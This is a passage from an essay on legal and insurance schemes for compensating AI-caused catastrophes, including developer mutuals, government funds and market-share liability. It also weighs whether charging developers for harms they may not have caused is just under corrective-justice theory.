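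Friedman isn't sure that C should always have to go bankrupt before A and B pay, because C might be close to a safety breakthrough, or its staff and technology might end up with a less careful owner. A and B could instead take over, for example, after C has paid a fixed dollar amount or a percentage of what it can pay, or when a government agency decides they should. These alternatives would weaken C's incentive to reduce its risk. Halving its yearly risk would save C $140 million a year if it had to pay the full $40 billion first, but only $35 million if A and B took over after $10 billion. Friedman would make up for this by treating A and B's payments as loans that C must repay, or by denying C government grants and legal protections.

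If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.7 percent a year, A's expected payment for C's disasters is $280 million a year, so A would have good reason to worry about C. Friedman argues in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that developers would respond by monitoring one another and sharing tools that make models safer. They might also agree to outside audits or insure one another through a mutual, as many of the largest American law firms do. Friedman thinks that if some developers became reckless because others would pay, the others would watch them more closely.

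### Whether developers would police one another

Suppose that inspections could halve C's risk. A would save $140 million a year and B $70 million. If the inspections cost $175 million a year, neither would pay for them alone, although their combined savings would exceed the cost. If they cost $100 million, A might pay the full amount while B benefited for free. Two companies could probably agree to split the cost, but free-riding would get worse as more developers joined and each one's share shrank.

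They would also need C's cooperation. C has no obvious reason to show competitors its unreleased models, and A might use what it learned to catch up. A may also gain customers if C gets into trouble. American nuclear operators in 1979 mostly served separate regions and had much less to lose by sharing what they knew.

Congress added the charge on all reactors in 1975, but Trout observes that nuclear operators formed no effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island. The delay may be weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because the charge was then small, at most $5 million per reactor. Still, it was the accident that convinced operators that one careless company could turn the public against all of them.

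Nuclear plant owners then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and gives their owners private report cards. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers only INPO members and uses the inspections to set premiums. INPO once passed damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and two senior executives at a plant owner were fired as a result. Peer pressure worked in that case partly because the commission could revoke the company's license. No American agency has comparable power over AI developers.

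Shared liability can also encourage companies to protect one another. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the company that built the reactor, and the case began to expose serious failings at both. They settled abruptly under pressure from other plant owners, who feared more bad publicity. Under Friedman's scheme, A and B would have a similar reason to help C in court, because they would owe nothing unless C lost. They might lend C their experts or keep quiet about what their inspectors had found. Developers might therefore work to prevent accidents but hide the causes of any that happened. An independent investigator with access to the inspection records would make the causes harder to hide.

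Antitrust law limits how far competitors can cooperate. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would survive the usual test, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but suggests writing an explicit exemption into the law. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that federal law already exempts insurers from many antitrust rules, though not from the rules against boycotts. A mutual therefore couldn't arbitrarily refuse to insure a new developer.

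An exemption could also help developers form a cartel. They could require audits that only large companies can afford, or use safety meetings to fix prices. An agreement to slow down is especially awkward because, in Gan's model, a common limit on speed reduces risk far more than safety spending alone, but antitrust law normally treats agreements among competitors to produce less as suspect. Congress could limit the exemption to agreements that a government agency has approved and that any developer can join on equal terms.

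### A fee for every training run

Trout's AI Disaster Insurance Program (2024) would require developers to buy insurance from the government, paying a fee for each large training run. If a government agency estimated that a disaster would cost $1 trillion, and the surveyed experts thought a training run had a 0.1 percent chance of causing one, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $1 billion.

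The government collects this risk-based charge in advance, which is a weakness because much of the danger depends on decisions made after training. A developer might pay a modest fee for a model it planned to keep on its own servers and then publish the weights. The government would need to charge a second fee on release.

Trout would spend at least some of the money on safety research, using a method called quadratic financing. Developers choose which projects to support, and the government adds more to projects with many supporters. To find a project's total, one takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots and squares the result. If three developers each give $1 million, the project receives $9 million, $6 million of it from the government, but if a single developer gives $3 million, the government adds nothing.

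The method rewards research that several developers find useful, which each would prefer somebody else to fund. Developers could abuse it by trading support for one another's projects or by pretending to be several contributors. Money spent on research also can't pay victims, so taxpayers would probably have to provide most of the compensation after a disaster.

### Mutuals modeled on shipowners' clubs

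Shipowners began forming clubs to insure one another in 1855, when traditional insurers wouldn't cover their new liabilities for injuries and damage to other people's property. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) reports that twelve of these clubs now cover more than 90 percent of the world's large commercial ships. They share claims above $10 million and buy outside insurance up to $3.1 billion. Members can lose their cover if they neglect safety.

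Afroze proposes similar pools for finance, hiring and health care. They would include companies that sell AI systems and businesses that use them. Those above a certain size would have to join, such as a company that used AI for more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. Members with better audits and human oversight would pay less. Victims would claim from the pool without proving fault, and the pool could then recover the money from a member that had been negligent or broken its rules.

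The pools would suit frequent, moderate harms such as biased hiring better than catastrophes. Each pool would pay claims up to $50 million, share losses between $50 million and $500 million with the other pools, and rely on outside insurance for anything larger. Afroze didn't design them for frontier developers. A mutual for those companies would be very different from a shipping club because it would have perhaps five members, and one disaster could bankrupt all of them. Trout concedes that pooling doesn't spread such risks very well, but thinks a mutual would still be worthwhile because its members would invest in preventing losses.

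Trout proposes that the government require the few leading developers to buy at least about $2 billion of insurance against specific catastrophes, including biological attacks. A developer couldn't insure itself through a company it owned alone, as large companies often do. Instead, the government would encourage the developers to form a mutual by threatening to make insurance companies create a more expensive pool if they didn't. Insurers told Trout that a policy of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6 to 10 percent of its limit each year, and Trout expects the ordinary market to fail for coverage much above $500 million.

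The idea has some support in the industry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests a mutual for frontier developers, possibly alongside government support. Its coauthors include people at OpenAI, Anthropic and several insurers, though not all of them endorse every claim. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) considers a government backstop the option with the most capacity but the weakest political prospects, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act.

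Investors could provide some of the money through catastrophe bonds. They would put up cash in advance, earn high interest, and lose the cash if a specified disaster happened. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) estimates that five developers paying about $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. At $10 million per life, the higher figure would compensate for only 50 of the 20,000 deaths in the epidemic. One version of the bond would pay out when AI losses across the whole industry passed a threshold, so nobody would have to identify the responsible developer. The article acknowledges that this could weaken each developer's incentive to be careful.

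### Whether insurers reduce risk

The case for mutuals and compulsory insurance depends on insurers being able to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that they can, based on the history of cyber insurance. Insurers had little data on cyberattacks because most companies didn't have to report them. They relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details, and usually set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

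Insurers also found that lawyers could reduce claims without reducing attacks. The lawyers they supplied sometimes kept investigators from writing down what had gone wrong, so that plaintiffs couldn't use it in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same from AI insurers and would rather have governments require companies to report risks and incidents.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and require protections such as two-factor authentication. Trout's best evidence comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers' premiums implied a serious accident about once every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government study had estimated once every 20,000 years. The insurers' estimate proved much closer to the actual rate. Trout also credits insurers with part of the large fall in critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants,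 though the NRC tightened its rules over the same period.

Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance but did the underlying research before joining it. The nuclear example is encouraging, but nuclear insurers could send engineers to inspect a limited number of reactors that changed slowly. AI models change every few months, and outsiders can't easily judge whether their safeguards work. Trout argues that even crude premiums based on a developer's size would slow the race by making growth more expensive. They might, but like a compute charge, they would discourage safe developers as well as dangerous ones.

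Both sides want companies to report more, and Trout says that even skeptics accept that specialized insurers and mutuals can reduce losses. Trout prefers strict liability, warning that an insurer with no competitors may try to keep safety standards low if courts judge negligence by what the rest of the industry does. The evidence supports a specialized mutual with inspectors more strongly than a general requirement that developers buy insurance.

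### Funds compared with market-share suits

A fund can pay much sooner. After Three Mile Island, insurers were ready to help by the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. The insurers advanced living expenses and later replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. But the last lawsuit ended only in 2003, 24 years after the accident, so Price-Anderson sped up emergency help more than the final settlement. The widow would wait at least as long in a market-share suit, while experts for four developers argued over how dangerous each model was.

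The claimant would also have less to prove. A fund could accept the notes from the attackers' laboratory as evidence that an AI model had helped, and settle that question for all 20,000 deaths together. It would still need a rule for cases where AI's role was unclear. The vaccine program can presume causation because doctors have studied many similar injuries, but nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes. Friedman's scheme would not help in these cases, because it pays only after a court has found a particular developer liable.

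A fund that replaced lawsuits could leave developers with less reason to be careful. If contributions were flat, the most reckless developer would pay no more than the others. If they were based on risk, that developer would gain by hiding problems the assessors had missed. A fund could reduce this problem by paying victims first and then suing the responsible developer if investigators identified it, much as Afroze's pools would do with negligent members. The fund could afford a better investigation than the widow. The developers should probably not control the decision to sue, since they might be reluctant to sue one another.

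Neither approach could cover the worst disasters. At $10 million per life, the epidemic's deaths alone would come to $200 billion, about twelve times what Price-Anderson can pay after a single accident. Five developers could save that much in ten years by contributing $4 billion a year each, which the largest could probably afford by now. If the attackers had used C's model and C was a foreign company that had never contributed, a fund would still pay the families, who would lose C's share in a market-share suit under several liability. With a fund, however, the other developers would be paying for a competitor that undercut them partly by not contributing.

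## Whether it is just to charge a developer for harm it may not have caused

Under a market-share rule or a fund, the widow in the epidemic case might get most of her money from developers whose models the attackers never used. That may be sensible policy if it makes developers more careful or pays families sooner. But when a court orders a company to pay damages, it normally also finds that the company wronged the recipient. Some legal philosophers think that better deterrence can't justify such an order if the company didn't wrong that person.

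### A wrong between two people

According to the theory of corrective justice, people who wrongfully injure others have a duty to make them whole, and tort law enforces that duty. Two of the theory's leading defenders, the law professor Ernest Weinrib and the philosopher Jules Coleman, share an argument about the form of a lawsuit, which Zipursky (2003) explains in *Civil Recourse, Not Corrective Justice*. A careless driver pays the pedestrian he hit, and the amount depends on how badly he hurt her. If courts only wanted to discourage careless driving, they could fine him instead and spend the money on roads. Weinrib and Coleman think paying the pedestrian makes sense only if the driver owes her the money because of what he did to her.

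Zipursky doubts that the law recognizes such a duty before a court rules. On this alternative view, tort law lets victims act against the people who wronged them, and the state steps in only when a victim sues. On either view, the defendant must have wronged the plaintiff.

*Incertidumbre causal* (Weinrib, 2025), a Spanish translation of a 2016 article, describes the defendant and the plaintiff as the doer and the sufferer of the same injustice, linked by causation. On this view, a judge can't add up the harm a group of companies did to a group of victims and divide the damages among the companies. Weinrib calls that distributive justice, the sharing of benefits and burdens within a group.

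### Justice Richardson's dissent

Three of the seven judges on the California Supreme Court dissented in *Sindell*. Writing for them, Justice Richardson argued roughly as follows:

1. A court should make a company pay for an injury only if the company probably caused it.
2. Judith Sindell had sued five of about 200 DES makers, and any one of them with a small share of the market probably had nothing to do with her injury.
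3. The company can't prove its innocence, because it knows no more than she does about whose pills her mother took.
4. The court will therefore make companies pay even though they probably harmed nobody in the case.

Sindell's lawyers replied in a letter that a company that hadn't injured one daughter had injured another, so the dispute was over "a mere matching of plaintiffs and defendants". Richardson answered that tort law had required this matching for more than a hundred years.

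Richardson also thought the rule unfair to other injured people. A plaintiff who knows which company hurt her can sue only that company, and she collects nothing if it is bankrupt. In the three-developer example, suppose C is bankrupt and a catastrophe does $1 trillion of harm. Under a compute rule, A and B owe the victims $800 billion if no one can tell whose model the attackers used. But if the police find a hard disk proving it was C's, the victims get nothing.

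The majority argued that drug companies could bear the cost better than the daughters could. Richardson replied that wealth is an unreliable sign of fault, and that courts would end up applying one law to rich defendants and another to poor ones.

### Whether payments even out

The majority's main answer was that each company's total payments would roughly match the harm done by its own DES. This works only if there are many separate injuries. In the epidemic, a developer with a quarter share would pay for 5,000 of the 20,000 deaths, although its model had contributed to either all of them or none.

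The philosopher Arthur Ripstein and Zipursky use the totals in a different argument, which Geistfeld summarizes in *The Doctrinal Unity of Alternative Liability and Market-Share Liability* (2006). A large DES maker could hardly deny that its pills had injured some of the daughters. If it told each daughter that she probably wasn't one of them, it would avoid liability to all of them while admitting that it had injured some. Ripstein and Zipursky think a court may stop a company from taking both positions, as long as the company pays only for roughly the harm it did.

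This argument fits corrective justice fairly well, because the company has wronged people and the only doubt is which ones. It doesn't transfer to the epidemic, because three of the four developers may never have helped anyone cause a catastrophe, and each can deny liability to every victim without contradicting itself. The argument would work better for common crimes. If criminals had used the four models in thousands of frauds and the police could rarely tell which model was used in each, every careless developer would almost certainly have contributed to some of them.

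The legal theorist Richard Wright, whose test of causation came up in the discussion of the two fires, defends market-share liability as second best. In his view, each company would ideally pay the people it injured, but if nobody can identify them, it should at least pay a total that matches the harm it caused. Wright and Puppe (2016) use this reasoning to explain why New York doesn't let DES makers escape liability by proving that they didn't cause a particular plaintiff's injury, since excusing companies from individual cases would distort their shares of the total. A single catastrophe has no long-run total to protect, so a developer that can prove the attackers didn't use its model has a strong claim to escape liability.

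Weinrib rejects the appeal to totals even for DES. Pills sold in New York pharmacies posed no danger to a woman who bought hers in California, so many of the companies had wronged other people but not this plaintiff. How narrowly a court defines the market also depends on which records survive, so the same company might owe a large share in one case and a small share in the next. Defining the market nationally removes that luck, but only by giving up the connection between the company and the particular victim.

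### Pointing at the other defendants

Geistfeld's defense relies on a contradiction between the defendants' denials, not on totals. Suppose three hunters, instead of the two in the California case, fire carelessly toward a man and one of them hits him. Each can truthfully say that one of the other two probably did it, since the chance is two in three. If the court accepts this defense from all three, it has in effect decided that nobody shot him, although everyone agrees that one of them did.

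Geistfeld concludes that a defendant can't escape liability by blaming the other defendants if the same argument would free them all. The plaintiff must first prove that each defendant may have wrongfully caused the harm, that at least one of them did, and that each would be liable if it were the one that did. Courts already reason this way about fires that merge and about workers who breathed asbestos from several suppliers. Geistfeld thinks this approach keeps the ordinary standard of proof, because the plaintiff shows that the group more likely than not caused the injury.

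A defendant is liable only for the risk it added to the group's total. If a woman whose mother took DES sues six manufacturers that each had 10 percent of the market, there is a 60 percent chance that one of them made the pills. Each should pay 10 percent of her damages, rather than the one-sixth it would owe if the six had to cover all of them. Geistfeld therefore rejects Wisconsin's rule, under which a single company may owe the full amount, and New York's, under which a company pays even if it can't have caused the injury.

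This argument applies to AI better than the others do, because it requires neither many injuries nor identical products. Geistfeld would divide damages according to risk and suggests calling this "risk-adjusted" liability. A bus company that owns 51 percent of the buses in town may have much safer drivers than its rival, so its share of the buses is a poor measure of its share of the danger. A developer's share of compute is likewise a poor measure of its share of the risk.

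Geistfeld would also let courts estimate the shares roughly, as they do with other damages. If a careless driver permanently disables a law student, she can recover the income she would have earned as a lawyer, although nobody can prove the amount. Allowing rough estimates helps with the poor data on AI risk, but only up to a point, because plausible errors could change C's share of a $1 trillion loss by as much as $720 billion.

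Geistfeld also considers it important why the evidence is missing. DES makers sold versions of a drug that patients couldn't tell apart, so their own conduct created the problem. Asbestos makers sold different branded products, and evidence disappeared mainly because time passed, so a worker must still prove that he breathed a particular company's fibers. In the epidemic, the attackers wiped their own computers, and none of the developers took part in that or wanted it. But the developers chose to publish their weights, knowing they would have no record of who used them. That makes it fairer to hold the missing evidence against them than against a company that hosts its model and keeps logs.

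### Full damages from careless developers

Ripstein and Zipursky treat the real case of the two hunters as a tie. Each hunter was 50 percent likely to have fired the shot, and the court broke the tie in the victim's favor. If four developers are equally likely to have caused a harm, each has a 25 percent chance of having done so, and there is no tie to break. Weinrib objects that this approach would deny the victim help just when a third careless hunter had made the proof harder.

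Weinrib argues instead that a person's right not to be injured continues after the injury, as a right to compensation. One hunter injured the man, and the other's careless shot prevented him from proving who had done it. Both therefore interfered with the same right, and he can recover full compensation from either. Sandy Steel, reviewing this debate for Jotwell in 2018, calls it controversial to treat the right not to be injured and the right to compensation as one right.

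Weinrib says that a DES daughter could also recover in full if her mother had used one pharmacy and several known makers had supplied it, because every supplier would have endangered her. The epidemic is more like that pharmacy than the national DES market, because the attackers could download any of the four models, so each developer exposed the widow's husband to the same danger. If all four were careless, Weinrib's reasoning would let her claim full damages from any of them, which is more than a market-share rule would give her.

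But if one of the four was careful, she would get nothing from any of them. Weinrib requires every possible source of the injury to be wrongful, because otherwise the victim may not have suffered a wrong. The attackers in the epidemic certainly wronged her husband, but perhaps no developer did.

Geistfeld's approach is less drastic. If the four models were equally likely sources and one developer was careful, there would be a 75 percent chance that one of the three careless developers supplied the model, and the widow could recover 75 percent of her damages from them. If two developers were careful, the chance would fall to 50 percent, which is not "more likely than not", and she would again get nothing. But good safeguards should also make a model a less likely source. If each of the two careful models would have refused nine in ten requests, and the attackers chose a model at random and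 succeeded on the first try, the two careless developers would account for about 91 percent of the risk, and her claim against them would go forward.

### Whether creating a risk is a wrong

If two hunters are equally careless and only luck decides whose shot hits someone, it can seem unfair that one owes a fortune and the other owes nothing. Some scholars conclude that the real wrong is exposing someone to an unreasonable risk, which both hunters did. On that view, all four careless developers wronged the widow's husband, and a court that charges each developer for its share of the risk makes that developer pay for its own conduct.

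The usual reply is that a risk that never leads to harm injures nobody. Weinrib thinks carelessness wrongs a particular person only when it injures that person. Geistfeld adds that courts don't treat exposure to risk as the injury. A DES daughter can easily prove that a company with 10 percent of the market exposed her to a 10 percent chance of being its victim. If that exposure were the wrong, courts would have had little reason to argue about causation, and the wounded man could have sued just one of the hunters for half his damages. But courts generally require a plaintiff relying on the hunters' case to sue everyone who might have caused the harm.

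If the wrong is creating risk, it is also unclear why developers should pay only after a catastrophe, and only the people it injured. Geistfeld gives practical reasons to wait for an injury. With a risk of 1 in 10,000, waiting produces one lawsuit instead of as many as 10,000, and the person who needs the money gets more of it. The three invented developers create about $10 billion of expected harm a year. If they paid everyone on Earth for being exposed to that risk, each person would get roughly $1.25. Nobody would sue over that amount, although a government could collect the total as a tax.

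Even David Rosenberg, who supports claims based on risk, thinks deterrence is the strongest and perhaps the only justification for them. Rosenberg adds that handling such claims together gives people the compensation and insurance they would rationally choose for themselves. Those are good reasons for a public program, but they don't show that a developer wronged someone its model never harmed.

### A careful developer pays for a reckless one

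In the three-developer example, suppose B takes every reasonable precaution, C is reckless, and C's model causes a $1 trillion catastrophe. B's liability depends on the legal rule and on whether investigators can identify C's model as the cause. The table assumes that the other developers pay their own shares.

| Arrangement | B pays if nobody can identify the model | B pays if investigators identify C's model |
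|---|---|---|
| Market-share suit for negligence | $0 | $0 |
| Market-share suit under strict liability, by compute | $300 billion | $0 |
| Market-share suit under strict liability, by risk | $100 billion | $0 |
| Fund that charges its members by risk after the event | $100 billion | $100 billion |

In a negligence suit, B pays nothing because it was careful. Under strict liability, Geistfeld's argument could justify charging B, because B would have been liable if the attackers had used its model. Charging B by its share of compute would still be unfair, since B uses 30 percent of the compute but creates only 10 percent of the risk.

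Charging B by risk is easier to defend, because B's expected payments would match the harm it should expect to cause. But after the catastrophe B would have paid $100 billion for deaths it did not cause, and it couldn't count on later cases in which it paid less than the harm it caused. The payment is fair as the price of a risk B chose to take, but it would be a mistake to call it compensation for a wrong B did to the victims.

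The fund charges B even when everyone knows that C was responsible, so arguments based on missing evidence cannot justify the charge. A fund that makes solvent developers cover a bankrupt rival's debts, as Friedman proposes, needs a justification outside corrective justice.

### Licenses, taxes and shared profits

Workers' compensation shows how a legislature can provide a substitute for causation. Gifford (2006) points out in *The Death of Causation* that wrongdoing and causation together used to determine who could collect and who had to pay. Workers' compensation laws dropped both requirements but replaced them with written rules about which injuries qualify and which employers contribute. Gifford thinks courts that relaxed the causation requirement in product cases have failed to create an adequate substitute, and probably cannot create one.

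Congress could similarly require developers to pay into a fund as a condition of a license to develop frontier models. This requirement would not imply that B had wronged anybody, just as the tax on vaccines does not imply that a particular dose injured someone. Richardson also preferred to leave the DES problem to the legislature, and mentioned a proposal for a tribunal that would pay victims from a tax on all manufacturers.

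B could still ask why it should pay instead of the general public. The legal scholar Emmanuel Voyiakis, whose article Steel was reviewing, offers one answer. He thinks a burden is easier to justify if people's choices could affect whether it fell on them, and if they had good reason to value having that choice. In the hunters' case, men in the same party could have agreed to use different bullets, so it is fair to hold them responsible for the confusion. Hunters from separate parties couldn't have done so, and Voyiakis would not make them pay.

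Steel doubts that this idea works for lawsuits. The defendant's chance to create confusion about the cause has no moral value, so it is odd to base liability on it. The idea seems better suited to a fund that developers join in advance, because a developer can value the chance to run a profitable but dangerous business and knows the terms before it starts. How the contribution is set also matters. A developer can lower a risk-based contribution by being careful, but under a flat charge it can only choose whether to stay in the business.

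Another reason to charge developers is that they earn money from frontier models while strangers, including people who have never used AI, bear part of the risk. It seems unfair for developers to keep the gains and leave the losses with the families of the dead, even if nobody was careless. This argument differs from the one about wealth that Richardson criticized, because a rich company with no AI business would owe nothing.

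The profit argument is a better reason for B to pay for its own accidents than for C's, because B's profits come from B's models. It applies to C's catastrophe only if the danger is shared, for example because B published weights that C built on, or because competition from B pushed C to move faster. Otherwise, B can fairly complain that it is paying for a rival that gained an advantage by being reckless. In that case, the fund should first collect everything it can from C. Taxpayers might reasonably cover some of the rest, since the public also benefits from AI.

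The justification also affects how much each developer should contribute. If developers should pay because they profit, revenue is the natural measure, and A would owe the most. If they should pay because of the danger they create, C would owe the most. A legislature could combine the two, but it should settle the formula before any catastrophe. A developer that first learned of the charge afterward would have had no chance to reduce its risk, buy insurance or leave the business.
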